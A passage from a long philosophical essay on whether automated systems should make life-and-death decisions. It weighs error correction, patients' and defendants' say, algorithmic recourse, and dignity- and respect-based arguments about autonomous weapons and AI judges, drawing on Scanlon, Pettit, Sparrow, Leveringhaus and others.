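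In defence against an attack, waiting to check a target can also lead to deaths, so whether to wait depends on which choice would lead to fewer deaths on average. Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object that is 99% likely to be a missile, which would kill 50 sailors if it hit, and 1% likely to be an airliner with 200 people on board. A human could tell which it is with certainty, but the check takes twenty seconds. Waiting for it saves 0.01 × 200 = 2 lives on average. For each percentage point the delay adds to the missile's chance of getting through, an average of 0.99 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.495 more sailors die. The ship should therefore wait if the delay adds less than about 4 points and fire at once if it adds more.

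*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* argues for restricting machines that kill people but would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that target objects. When such a system shoots down an incoming shell, a false alarm usually wastes ammunition and a delay can lead to deaths, so both considerations favour letting the machine act.

When there is no time for an appeal, people can still do much of the checking in advance. A patient waiting for a liver could see and contest the data behind her ranking months before an organ arrives. If the program has recorded the wrong blood type, she can have it corrected then without delaying anyone else.

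## Autonomy: having a say in what happens to one's life

An appeal can save lives by catching errors, but people may also want one because it gives them a say in what happens to them. Suppose a hospital program decides which of 1,000 patients should have a risky operation, and patients can contest its decisions. Their objections change 20 decisions, ten for the better and ten for the worse, so as many people die as would have if nobody could object. Many patients would still want to be able to object.

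Some philosophers defend the wish to have a say in one's own life by stressing the value of choosing for oneself, and others by stressing the danger of living under unchecked power. Still others point out that people can't plan their lives if they can't reverse a decision that ruins the plan.

### Choosing for oneself

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives several reasons for wanting what happens to us to depend on our own choices. A diner who orders from a menu usually gets food she likes, because she knows her own tastes. A man who buys his wife an anniversary present wants to pick it himself, even if she would pick something she liked better, because the present is supposed to express his feelings. And where adults normally choose whom to marry, having someone else choose for you suggests you aren't competent to choose for yourself.

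The diner has this reason to order for herself only if she chooses well. If she doesn't know the cuisine, she may do better to let a friend order. Similarly, a patient who knows nothing about surgery may do better to let a program decide.

The husband's reason applies to some medical decisions but not others. Whether to endure a year of painful treatment for a small chance of survival depends on what the patient cares about, so a program that decided this for her would take away a say she has reason to want. She loses no such say if a program determines whether a shadow on her scan is a tumour, because the answer doesn't depend on her values.

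How insulting it is to have someone else choose for you depends on whether other people get to choose for themselves. A city that sent only its poorest defendants to an automated court would be treating them as people whose say doesn't count. If the city sent every defendant there, nobody could complain of being singled out.

Scanlon's reasons for valuing choice give little support to a defendant who wants a human judge, since an automated court could leave him the same choices he has in a human one, such as whether to testify.

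### What people give up to stay in charge

Control usually helps people get what they want, so it is hard to tell whether they also value it for itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate these two reasons for valuing control. Participants could keep the right to make a decision about money or hand it over to someone else. They stated the least they would accept from the other person before handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive. Later they priced the same two prospects as gambles that involved no decision.

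Suppose a person would hand over a decision only for a gamble worth at least $12 to her, when keeping the decision would leave her with a gamble worth $10. Someone who cared only about money would value the two gambles equally, so the right to decide is worth $2 to her in itself. A large majority of participants valued the right in this way. If staying in charge is one of a person's ends, paying something for it can be rational because it serves that end. But these participants already had the right to make the decision, which was about money, whereas a defendant never had the right to decide his own case.

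*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on how people trade control against better outcomes. The abstract gives 841 participants, though the three samples add up to 631. Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The expert and the algorithm each either gave advice that the participant could reject or acted automatically. Each offered an expected return of 21% or 3% in the two investment experiments, and found matches with 95% or 75% accuracy in the dating experiment.

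The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained:

| Experiment | Algorithm's benefits | Human's benefits | Control over algorithm | Control over human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Imagined dating | 10.1% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Control made no significant difference when participants invested real money, but in dating it mattered more than accuracy. On average, people preferred an algorithm they could overrule to a human matchmaker they couldn't (5.55), and strongly preferred the human when they could overrule only the human (2.22). When they had equal control over both, they slightly preferred the human (about 3.1). An earlier paper by the same team, *The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (2024), also concluded that people's acceptance of automated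 decisions depends on benefits and control, not on who or what decides.

These results don't show that people value control for itself, because people may want control only where their own judgment adds something. A veto is useful in dating, where nobody knows better than you whom you would like to meet, but much less useful to an amateur investor who has an expert's advice. One pound is also too small a stake to reveal much about what people would want if their lives depended on the decision.

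The survey in *Position* comes closer to such decisions. Its 150 American respondents ranked equally accurate AI systems for driving and for allocating kidneys. In both cases, their favourite reasoned like a thoughtful human, was easy to understand and could be modified. The same system without the option to modify it came second, ahead of a modifiable one that reasoned in an unfamiliar way. Respondents therefore wanted to be able to adjust the system, but cared more about how it reasoned. However, they were imagining themselves as its users, and a kidney patient might be less pleased that her doctor could adjust the system that ranks her.

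### Living at someone else's mercy

Having a say can also protect people who never use it. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, because he thinks a free person must not be subject to anyone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

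A court that nobody can challenge has power over everyone it might try, even if it has never made a mistake. A perfect record wouldn't satisfy some people because they object to what the court could do to them, and the record only shows what it has done so far.

But the power Pettit worries about belongs to an agent who can choose how to use it. If a machine judge only applies a rule, the people who wrote the rule hold the power. The officials who run the court in *Mercy* could lower its threshold from 92% to 60%, and many more defendants would die. One defence would be to publish the threshold, let courts and voters overturn it, and let defendants challenge how the machine applied it. None of that requires a human to decide each case. A human judge whose decisions were final would have the same unchecked power, and her mood could also affect how she used it.

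Members of the public express similar fears. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Discussing a system that couldn't give reasons, one German participant said "there is no argument against the decision", and another replied that this put the machine on a level with God. Others worried about being among the 5% that a 95% accurate system gets wrong, and compared it to poker or dice.

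Another German participant feared that if every employer used the same program, he could send a thousand applications and get the same answer each time. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good customers. All three would refuse the same good customer only once in 8,000 cases (0.05³) if their errors were independent, but once in 20 if they shared a program. Having different deciders gives people another chance even when no one grants them an appeal. This helps a murder defendant less, because he can't take his case to a different court after the verdict.

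Participants also wanted to be able to ask for an exception even when a decision was correct under the rules. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability". A social housing worker said that a chatbot could explain how to pay the rent, but that a tenant who couldn't pay needed a human. Two Americans liked that phoning a credit card company twice can get two different answers.

Pettit would be less enthusiastic about that second phone call. A customer whose finances depend on who picks up the phone relies on a stranger's goodwill, and Pettit regards having to flatter and plead as a sign of domination. The same is true of a prisoner who begs a governor to spare him. Most condemned prisoners would presumably still rather have a governor to beg, but that is because he might save their lives. On Pettit's view, a right to have the case reopened would do more for their freedom than a chance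 of mercy.

### How algorithmic recourse works

To plan their lives, people need more than protection from other people's whims. Someone may be counting on a loan to buy a car, on the car to get to a better job, and on the job to support her family. If the bank refuses the loan, the whole plan fails. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that she has little reason to make such plans unless she can expect to get bad decisions reversed. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people whose driving licences had been suspended said they had lost their jobs.

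They use Pettit's later idea of a "robust" good, which provides a benefit now and would still provide it if things changed. A friend, for example, is someone who would still help you if you lost your money. Recourse is robust in this sense because it protects people against decisions that nobody has made yet. They also make the Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, and that recourse supports this capacity.

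Computer scientists give recourse a narrower meaning. In work by Berk Ustun and colleagues that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss, the system shows a person what she could change about herself to get a different decision. Suppose a lender's program subtracts twice an applicant's debts from her yearly income and approves the loan if the result is at least $30,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $8,000 scores $24,000, so the program rejects her. It could show her that she would be approved if she earned $6,000 more or paid off $3,000 of debt. If earning an extra dollar and paying off a dollar of debt take her the same effort, paying off debt would be easier.

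In general, let *x* be the facts the program has about a person, and let *f*(*x*) be −1 for a refusal and 1 for an approval. The program searches the set of changes open to her, *A*(*x*), for the change *a* that takes the least effort and makes

*f*(*x* + *a*) = 1.

This advice is useful only if the program measures effort correctly. In an example from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, a university rejects a student with a test score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0. He could get in by raising his score to 1500 or his average to 3.6. They assume that raising his average by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining 10 test points, so raising it by 0.6 should take as much effort as gaining 60. They miscalculate this as 600 and conclude that he should retake the test, which by their own assumption would take five times as much effort as raising his grades.

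Other problems arise even when the calculations are correct. By the time the applicant has paid off her debt, the lender may have raised its threshold. The program may recommend two changes that she can't make together, such as working longer hours and finishing a degree. It may also recommend something so difficult that the advice only encourages her to blame herself for failing.

If the applicant had already paid off the $3,000 and the lender's records were out of date, she would need to have the records corrected instead of changing her finances. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this an appeal, and suggest that a refusal letter should offer both routes. It would list the changes that would reverse the decision, give a contact for people who already meet the conditions, and set a deadline for others to make the changes.

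### Why this fails when the decision is death

A recipient can act on the letter only if she lives long enough. A refused borrower can pay off her debt and apply again next year, but an executed prisoner has no further chance. Similarly, a liver patient whom a transplant program rejects for drinking could stop, but she may die before completing the months of sobriety it requires.

A person can't change some features. If the program ranks the patient low because she is 70, *A*(*x*) contains nothing that would help her. A murder defendant can't change where he was on the night of the crime. A machine judge could truthfully tell him that he would have gone free if a camera had filmed him elsewhere, but he can act on this only if such a film exists. He would then need an appeal, which can correct what the court believes about the past.

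Other people can sometimes act for someone who can't act for herself. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a patient on morphine whose insurer has refused to pay for her treatment, and argue that her family and friends should be able to challenge the decision on her behalf. The same right would help a patient who was unconscious while a program decided whether to keep treating her. After her death, her family and friends could still clarify the record, but they couldn't restore her plans.

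The planning argument is better understood as applying to everyone who might one day face the system. A person who knows she could contest a mistaken death sentence can plan with more confidence, even if nobody ever accuses her of anything. But if her chance of wrongful execution is one in ten million, it can hardly affect her plans, and the possibility of losing her licence or loan threatens them much more. The argument is therefore strongest for everyday decisions, and for patients or prisoners who already know that a fatal decision may be coming.

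### Knowing why, when nothing can be done

A person may have a claim to understand a decision even if she can't change it. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* distinguishes practical agency, the ability to act on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to make sense of one's situation and decide what to think about it. It illustrates the difference with two real cases.

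Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, lost a job opportunity at the Red Cross because a background check confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who had faced a drugs charge. Once she knew this, she could try to correct the records, though some companies refused. She had a claim to this information on grounds of practical agency, because it could help her undo the harm.

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. A screening program reported to her building's manager that he had a disqualifying criminal record, without giving details, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. His mother learned the reason for the rejection too late for it to help. Rubel and colleagues argue that she was still entitled to know the reason, because without it she couldn't understand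 what had happened to her family. They compare withholding such information to lying out of kindness, which can wrong a person even if it makes no difference to what she does.

This argument does apply to someone about to die. A condemned man with an hour left and no appeal can still want to know whether the court disbelieved his alibi or never looked at it. According to Rubel and colleagues, his claim to this information is particularly strong because a conviction is presented as resting on something he is responsible for. His family may want the same information after his death.

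Getting an explanation is much less than having a say in the decision, and a machine might be able to give a better explanation than a human court. American juries usually convict people without giving reasons. Rubel and colleagues say that their arguments apply to many human systems too, although they suspect that people recognise the failings of human decision-makers more easily than those of automated systems.

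### When people choose to give up their say

If autonomy means choosing for oneself, a person can exercise it by letting a machine decide. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the machine over a doctor when the machine succeeded in 95% of cases and the doctor in 75%. A hospital that refused to let patients make this choice would reduce their autonomy, even if it meant to protect it.

People can also have good reason to give up later choices. Each patient in Francis and Karhu's example is safer with a robot that nobody can stop. Anyone who has surgery under anaesthetic gives up her say for a few hours, whether a person or a robot operates. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* warns that consenting to a decision process is not the same as being able to contest its results. A patient who agrees to let a program rank her does not by itself give up the right to question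 the ranking. Whether she has given up that right depends on what the hospital told her and what other options she had.

People who can't choose who decides may also ask why machines should be different, since others already make many of the decisions that keep them alive. Engineers decide how long traffic lights stay red, and regulators decide which drugs are safe. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that patients in Britain can refuse treatment for any reason, but professionals decide which tests to run and how to process the samples. A patient quoted in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, saw no reason for patients to have a say about AI, because doctors don't ask patients for permission to use a computer or read particular books.

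Pettit's account offers a partial answer. We can sue the engineers, complain about the doctor and vote out the government that appoints the regulators, so these people don't have unchecked power over us. If no such checks apply to a machine's decisions, using it takes away some of our freedom. But if we can hold its operators to account in the same ways, not having chosen the machine is no more troubling than not having chosen the engineers.

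### A right to refuse the machine

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm think patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. One of their reasons is that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it. They also cite the bias and opacity of AI systems, and say patients may rationally worry about what the spread of AI will do to society.

The first reason fits Scanlon's account of choice, since a patient facing a frightening diagnosis may not yet know what she wants. But it is a reason to have a doctor to talk to, and she could have one even if a program had read her scan. Bias and opacity are reasons to doubt the program's answer, and they would weaken if it proved accurate for patients like her. But the worry about society could justify refusing even a perfect program. Like someone who won't buy from a company she disapproves of, the patient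 may not want to take part in a change she thinks is harmful, although her refusal alone will hardly slow it.

A later paper by Ploug and Holm, *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022), argues that patients should have this right and that the second opinion need not come from a physician. A patient could then question a diagnosis without having to reject machines. A second program could provide the opinion, as long as it didn't share the first one's mistakes.

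A right to refuse also requires an alternative. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, asked what would happen if AI became the normal way to read scans and humans lost the skill. Patients could still refuse the AI, but they would have to accept a worse reading or none. A participant in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, discussing decisions for someone else, said she would refuse an AI that only saved time. If no human could do the job, she would agree unhappily, because then "you're kind of forced to".

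### The price of a veto

When people have a real alternative to an automated decision, using it can kill them. Suppose a program picks the better of two treatments in 95 cases out of 100, and patients can overrule it. Each veto either corrects an error or introduces one, so vetoes reduce errors only if the program was wrong in more than half of the vetoed cases. If patients overrule ten of the 100 decisions at random, they correct 0.5 errors on average and introduce 9.5, which raises the total from 5 to 14.

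Some patients could beat that standard easily. A woman who knows that her records leave out a dangerous allergy has an excellent reason to overrule a program that relies on them. Someone with only a bad feeling about the treatment probably doesn't. If she values having the final say enough to accept the extra risk, that can be a reasonable choice, as it can be for a mountaineer to accept some danger for the sake of the climb. But both should know roughly how large the risk is, which for the patient means knowing roughly how often people like her are right when they overrule the program.

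People may not notice how little control they are given. Dietvorst and two colleagues reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results even slightly. Letting patients make small adjustments could be an easy way to persuade them to accept a good program, but it could equally persuade them to accept a bad one, since they may feel in charge without changing the outcome.

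The workshop participants were often willing to give up a say when a more accurate system might save their lives. Discussing a program that diagnoses strokes, one Finnish participant said that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". Others preferred a less accurate system for police investigations because they expected its results to be easier to challenge. That preference makes sense if the easier challenges would correct enough of the additional errors. Otherwise, they would be accepting a greater risk of wrongful arrest in exchange for a better chance to contest it.

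A refusal may also burden other people. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients' right to refuse the use of language models in their care is more than symbolic but not absolute. A hospital can often honour a refusal at little cost, for example by having a doctor write the notes. Patients have a weaker claim if the hospital would have to keep a second team of specialists for them, because the money for that team could have paid for someone else's treatment.

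## Respect: whether the decider must understand what a death is

Suppose a machine judge never convicted an innocent person, and everyone it tried had a full chance to contest its decisions. Neither fear of error nor the wish for a say would then be a reason to prefer a human judge. Some philosophers think the machine would still wrong the people it condemned, because it couldn't understand what it was taking from them. If these philosophers are right, the people Simpson and Müller describe, who would accept a higher risk of death to avoid being killed by a robot, may have a good reason after all.

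Philosophers call such objections deontological, meaning here that they would hold even if using the machine led to the best results. Most come from the debate about autonomous weapons.

### Killing as a relation between people

Thomas Nagel, who argued that death is bad because of what it takes away, also asked what soldiers owe the people they kill. In "War and Massacre" (1972), he says that whatever we do to someone intentionally should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation", even in war. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), builds an argument against autonomous weapons on this idea:

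1. An attack respects its target only if someone recognises him as a person and considers whether he has lost his protection, for instance by fighting.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, no person does this, and the weapon can't.
3. The attack therefore disrespects him, even if he is a combatant whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

The main difficulty, which Sparrow himself raises, is that the robot may only be a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom she will kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If she can respect the people her missile kills, an officer who launches a robot can respect the people it kills. Sparrow notes that people are uneasy about mines too, so the comparison may only make mines look worse. He also points out that the more someone praises a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the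 harder it is to see it as simply carrying out an officer's intention. But he accepts that some autonomous weapons are simple enough to count as tools.

On another reading, which Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Nagel is mainly concerned with why someone becomes a target. An army respects a soldier if it attacks him because he chose to fight, and disrespects a civilian if it attacks her because of her ethnicity or where she is. A weapon that attacked only combatants would draw this distinction correctly. Nagel adds that the target should be able to recognise the attitude behind the attack. A machine has no attitude, but the target might recognise that of the officer who sent it.

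Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead man can't suffer from it. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society takes an act to express. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and concludes that sending one expresses contempt for its targets. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons much weaker than critics would like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to support a treaty banning them.

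Conventions can give people real reasons. Spitting at a man's feet is an insult only because people take it as one, but he is still right to resent it. However, Sparrow can't use the convention to show that people were right to adopt it. If the horror of robots faded, as Simpson and Müller expect, so would the disrespect. The convention may also be weaker than he thinks, since people in the nine-country survey seemed to apply their principle against machines deciding over life and death only loosely.

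Even if autonomous weapons are disrespectful, the people they threaten may have good reason to prefer them. Sparrow discusses the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He grants that civilians in such a position may rationally prefer autonomous weapons. But he says their preference doesn't justify using the weapons, because they are choosing between two threats that others have imposed on them.

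### What dignity adds

Campaigners often say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. People have always had to make sense of death from natural causes and death at the hands of other people. The legal scholar Christof Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful executions, thought that these weapons introduced a new kind, "death by algorithm" (Heyns 2017).

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out the argument that killing by machine violates dignity. On this argument, the machine reduces a person to an object to be destroyed, and that person can't appeal to its humanity. The death is arbitrary because no human deliberated about it. The people on whose behalf the machine kills also lose some of their dignity, because they have given up the chance to make a moral decision.

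The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a more legal argument, which Sharkey also describes. The laws of war rest on the assumption that humans will apply them. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only if her actions do enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Applying these conditions takes interpretation, unlike applying the rules of chess. Asaro concludes that humans have a duty not to hand the decision over. But a machine that never erred would interpret the conditions correctly, so to object to it, Asaro needs his further claim that justice requires a human to weigh the evidence, whatever the result.

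The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that machines make death in war any more arbitrary than it already is. Someone programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers, and it attacks one soldier rather than the two beside him, though nobody chose him in particular. Much the same happens when an artillery crew shells a position and kills whoever is standing there.

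A critic could reply that the gunner at least knows what it is to die. Leveringhaus answers with NATO's bombing campaign in Kosovo, where pilots flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs on the coordinates they had received, and returned to base. He doubts that they had the value of human life at the front of their minds. This is good evidence that human killers often don't think about the people they kill, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have, and some arguments below depend on that difference.

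Dieter Birnbacher, another philosopher Sharkey discusses, thinks people use "dignity" too freely, sometimes to mean the whole of morality and sometimes to express strong feeling. He would limit it to a few basic rights of individuals, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or treated merely as a means to other people's ends. He doesn't accept that a machine humiliates people simply by killing them, but he thinks autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread, especially when only one side has the weapons and nobody can predict what they will do. However, remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

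Sharkey also describes a suggestion by Pop, who wrote about dignity for the Red Cross. If dignity is a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone, being killed by a lesser thing might be an insult to that rank. Pop notes that critics of the weapons don't argue this. They may be wise not to, since few people today would think a killing worse just because the killer had a lower rank than the victim.

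German law gives dignity a more definite role. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) cites a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the armed forces may not shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists have turned into a weapon, even to protect people on the ground. Shooting it down would use the passengers as a means of protecting others. Dignity here rules out trading some lives for others, as critics of autonomous weapons want it to. But it would also rule out the trade if a human minister gave the order, so the ruling doesn't show that machine decisions are worse.

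Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they compromise human dignity. Still, she thinks dignity is a poor basis for a campaign, because people disagree about what it means and many other weapons compromise it too. She is most convinced by the argument that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants. That is a strong reason to distrust such machines, but it wouldn't apply to one that never made mistakes.

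### Rights that soldiers give up only to each other

Skerker and colleagues offer an argument that avoids the word "dignity" and tries to explain why a robot differs from a missile. They start from the view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other without wronging each other. Their argument has five steps:

1. By enlisting, a soldier gives up his right against attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and they give up the same right to him.
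2. People can give up such a right only to a duty-bearer, someone who can understand moral duties and hold back because of them.
3. Understanding these duties requires a grasp of what a life is worth, which comes from having projects of one's own and knowing that one will die.
4. A machine has no such projects and no sense of its own death, so no soldier has given up any right to it.
5. An officer can't pass on to a machine the permission that enemy soldiers have given to her.

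An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs every soldier it kills, however carefully it selects them. No one signs a contract for the exchange of rights in the first step, but Skerker and colleagues think we can treat soldiers as having agreed to it because it lets each side defend its own people while limiting the suffering of both.

They support the last step with examples. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records hasn't given him permission to send them to another firm. An executive can't let his seven-year-old daughter take over his negotiations. They argue that a missile is different because the officer who fires it still selects the target and knows that she and her fellow citizens could die in a similar attack.

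Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma that threatens this argument. If a weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is only a tool, and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it may understand morality well enough to have moral duties. They accept the first half and reject the second. Soldiers break the rules of war through bad moral judgment, but also through factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical ones, such as reacting too slowly. A machine could therefore follow the rules better than soldiers by seeing more clearly and reacting faster, without understanding why the rules matter.

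That is a good answer to the dilemma, but the accountant example supports the argument less than it seems to. The client would object to her accountant sending her records to another firm because strangers would then read them. She probably wouldn't object if he ran the figures through tax software. An autonomous weapon makes its own selections, as the other firm would, but it understands no more than the software does, and the example doesn't show which similarity matters.

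The argument also makes a soldier's rights depend on the mind of whoever shoots him. Skerker and colleagues accept that an army of sadistic sociopaths would wrong the people it killed, because such soldiers can't see their enemies' lives as valuable. But ordinary armies probably contain a few sociopaths. Suppose one of them follows every rule and shoots an enemy soldier in a lawful attack, while the man beside him shoots another and grieves over it for years. It is hard to believe that only the first victim's rights were violated.

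Someone could also reject the starting point. Leveringhaus distinguishes theories of killing based on the killer's state of mind from those based on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for example by being responsible for an unjust threat. On the second kind of theory, a soldier who joins an unjust invasion may be liable to attack whatever the defenders send against him, and he has no complaint if they send a robot.

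Skerker and colleagues say they aim to put an existing aversion into precise terms, not to convince people who reject the equality of soldiers. They suspect that the aversion comes from how soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand the profession of soldiering, and note that such an understanding could produce the aversion even if it were mistaken. In that case, Skerker and colleagues would have explained the aversion without justifying it.

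### Whether critics idealise human soldiers

Purves and Jenkins argued earlier, with Bradley Strawser, that machines shouldn't kill because they can't act for the right reasons. They now acknowledge that this concern about motives could also favour machines. A machine can't spare a village out of compassion, but it can't burn one down out of hatred either, so machines would be preferable on this count if most soldiers killed from evil motives.

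In the paper with Skerker, they avoid this problem by arguing that the capacity to act for moral reasons matters, whether or not the soldier uses it. This makes the argument consistent but less attractive, because a soldier who could have thought about his enemies' lives but killed them out of hatred meets the standard as long as he followed the rules, while a machine that took every precaution to spare people does not.

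The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they aren't human. He thinks critics exaggerate what humans contribute. In his view, an autonomous weapon doesn't decide to take a life in the way a person does, because humans have already determined what kinds of people and objects it will attack. Soldiers sometimes fire into an area without knowing who is there, a practice called "reconnaissance by fire". They also have biases that lead them to break the laws of war. Heller also objects that deontological arguments would forbid autonomous weapons even if using them reduced civilian deaths.

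Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that no critic they know of assumes that humans behave well in war. They are concerned that a machine takes over a role that has always involved human judgment. A soldier who fires into an area may not know who is there, but he understands what it means to kill a person. They also question Heller's evidence that machines will do better. One of his figures, a weapon-detection rate of nearly 95%, comes from a promotional video for a product for finding concealed guns in places like shopping malls and hotels.

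That is a fair criticism of Heller's optimism, but it doesn't affect the question of what a flawless machine would lack. On this question, Schwarz and Renic are right that not knowing who a victim is differs from not knowing what death is. But a human's understanding can contribute very little, as one of their own examples shows. In Project Maven, an American targeting programme, a person may approve as many as 80 suggested targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The approver knows what death means but has hardly any time to think about it. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) ended the exchange with a response to Schwarz and Renic and the other contributors.

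### The power to hold fire

Leveringhaus rejects the argument from dignity but thinks something important is lost when no human is present at the moment of killing. A human soldier can refuse to shoot, and soldiers have often failed to fire on an enemy even when ordered to, sometimes out of pity. An autonomous weapon that has selected a person will carry out its programming, so nobody can reconsider the decision to kill him.

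Leveringhaus argues that killing an enemy soldier can be permissible and still be worse than letting him live, especially if the soldier has done nothing except be in the wrong place. This is his answer to the objection that a soldier who has no right to be spared loses nothing he was entitled to. He concedes that modern weapons had already made it harder to change one's mind, but a pilot at 15,000 feet still has to press the button. He thinks a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same fault as a fully autonomous one if its supervisor has almost no time to override it.

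Because the argument doesn't rely on anyone's rights, it allows trade-offs. Suppose human soldiers could lawfully kill 1,000 enemy soldiers but spare 50 of them out of pity, and also kill 20 civilians by mistake or in anger. Machines in their place would spare nobody out of pity and kill 5 civilians. Using the machines would save 15 civilians and kill 50 more enemy soldiers. The machines would be better if only unlawful deaths counted, but the humans would be better if every death counted, at least if the 50 spared soldiers didn't go on to kill many people themselves. Leveringhaus doesn't say how to weigh these deaths, only that the humanitarian gains from using machines must be high enough to justify the loss.

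A soldier who can refuse an order to kill can also kill against orders. Leveringhaus himself mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. He later faced charges for the murder of seventeen civilians.

An army could copy some of the effects of mercy by programming its weapons to spare, for instance, soldiers who are asleep or bathing. Those soldiers would survive, just as they would if someone had pitied them. But a rule can cover only situations that its programmers thought of, whereas a human soldier may decide not to shoot for a reason that nobody foresaw.

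### Judges who could be in the dock

Outside war, the decider often already has duties towards the person whose life is at stake. A defendant might want a judge who could one day be a defendant too. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) calls this role-reversibility. Frank Pasquale's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, quotes the paper's principle that those who exercise judgment should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects". In a democracy, citizens judge one another. A juror and a defendant could have been in each other's place, so both can see the trial as something citizens do to themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is valuable even if it makes verdicts no more accurate, and they say a legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

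Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in different ways. The film *Mercy* suggests one. Raven championed the automated court before it tried him, so the people who set up a machine court can be as exposed to its verdicts as anyone else. Citizens who voted for such a court could still say that they had imposed its rules on themselves, but not that one of them was carrying out the judgment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that both matter.

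Role-reversibility also depends more on the decider's position than on insight. Pasquale thinks litigants should be able to plead with someone who can feel what a prison stay would be like, but most judges have never served a sentence, and no judge has experienced an execution. A human judge does know, however, that she will die too and that a court could put her on trial.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. A program could shorten the sentences of old or ill defendants, but on their view this would presumably be leniency without mercy, because the program could never be in the defendant's position. A condemned man would probably not mind the difference if the program reduced his sentence, but he might if it upheld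 the sentence and he thought that a person would have felt sympathy for him.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in *Philosophy of AI*, applies Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect to judges and doctors. We owe people this respect simply because they are people, whatever they have achieved. Susienka argues that a judge or doctor shows it by taking responsibility for a decision and facing what it will mean for the person's life. On her view, an AI system can't do this, so a patient who learns from one that he will not get a life-saving treatment lacks something he deserves, even if every expert would have made the same decision.

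She adds that such systems judge people by statistics, whereas a person deserves a judgment about his own case. But doctors use statistics too. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 5% chance of killing him is reporting what happened to other people. The surgeon may know things about him that the figure leaves out, but if a program took those into account, the only difference would be the way the surgeon treats him.

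Susienka also thinks that handing over decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular defendant is reminded each time to ask whether the law is good. If people stop making such decisions, they may lose the ability to make them well and stop feeling responsible for how their society treats its members. This gives citizens a reason to keep human judges, but it is a weaker reason for a defendant, who might not want to risk a wrongful conviction so that other people can keep exercising their moral judgment.

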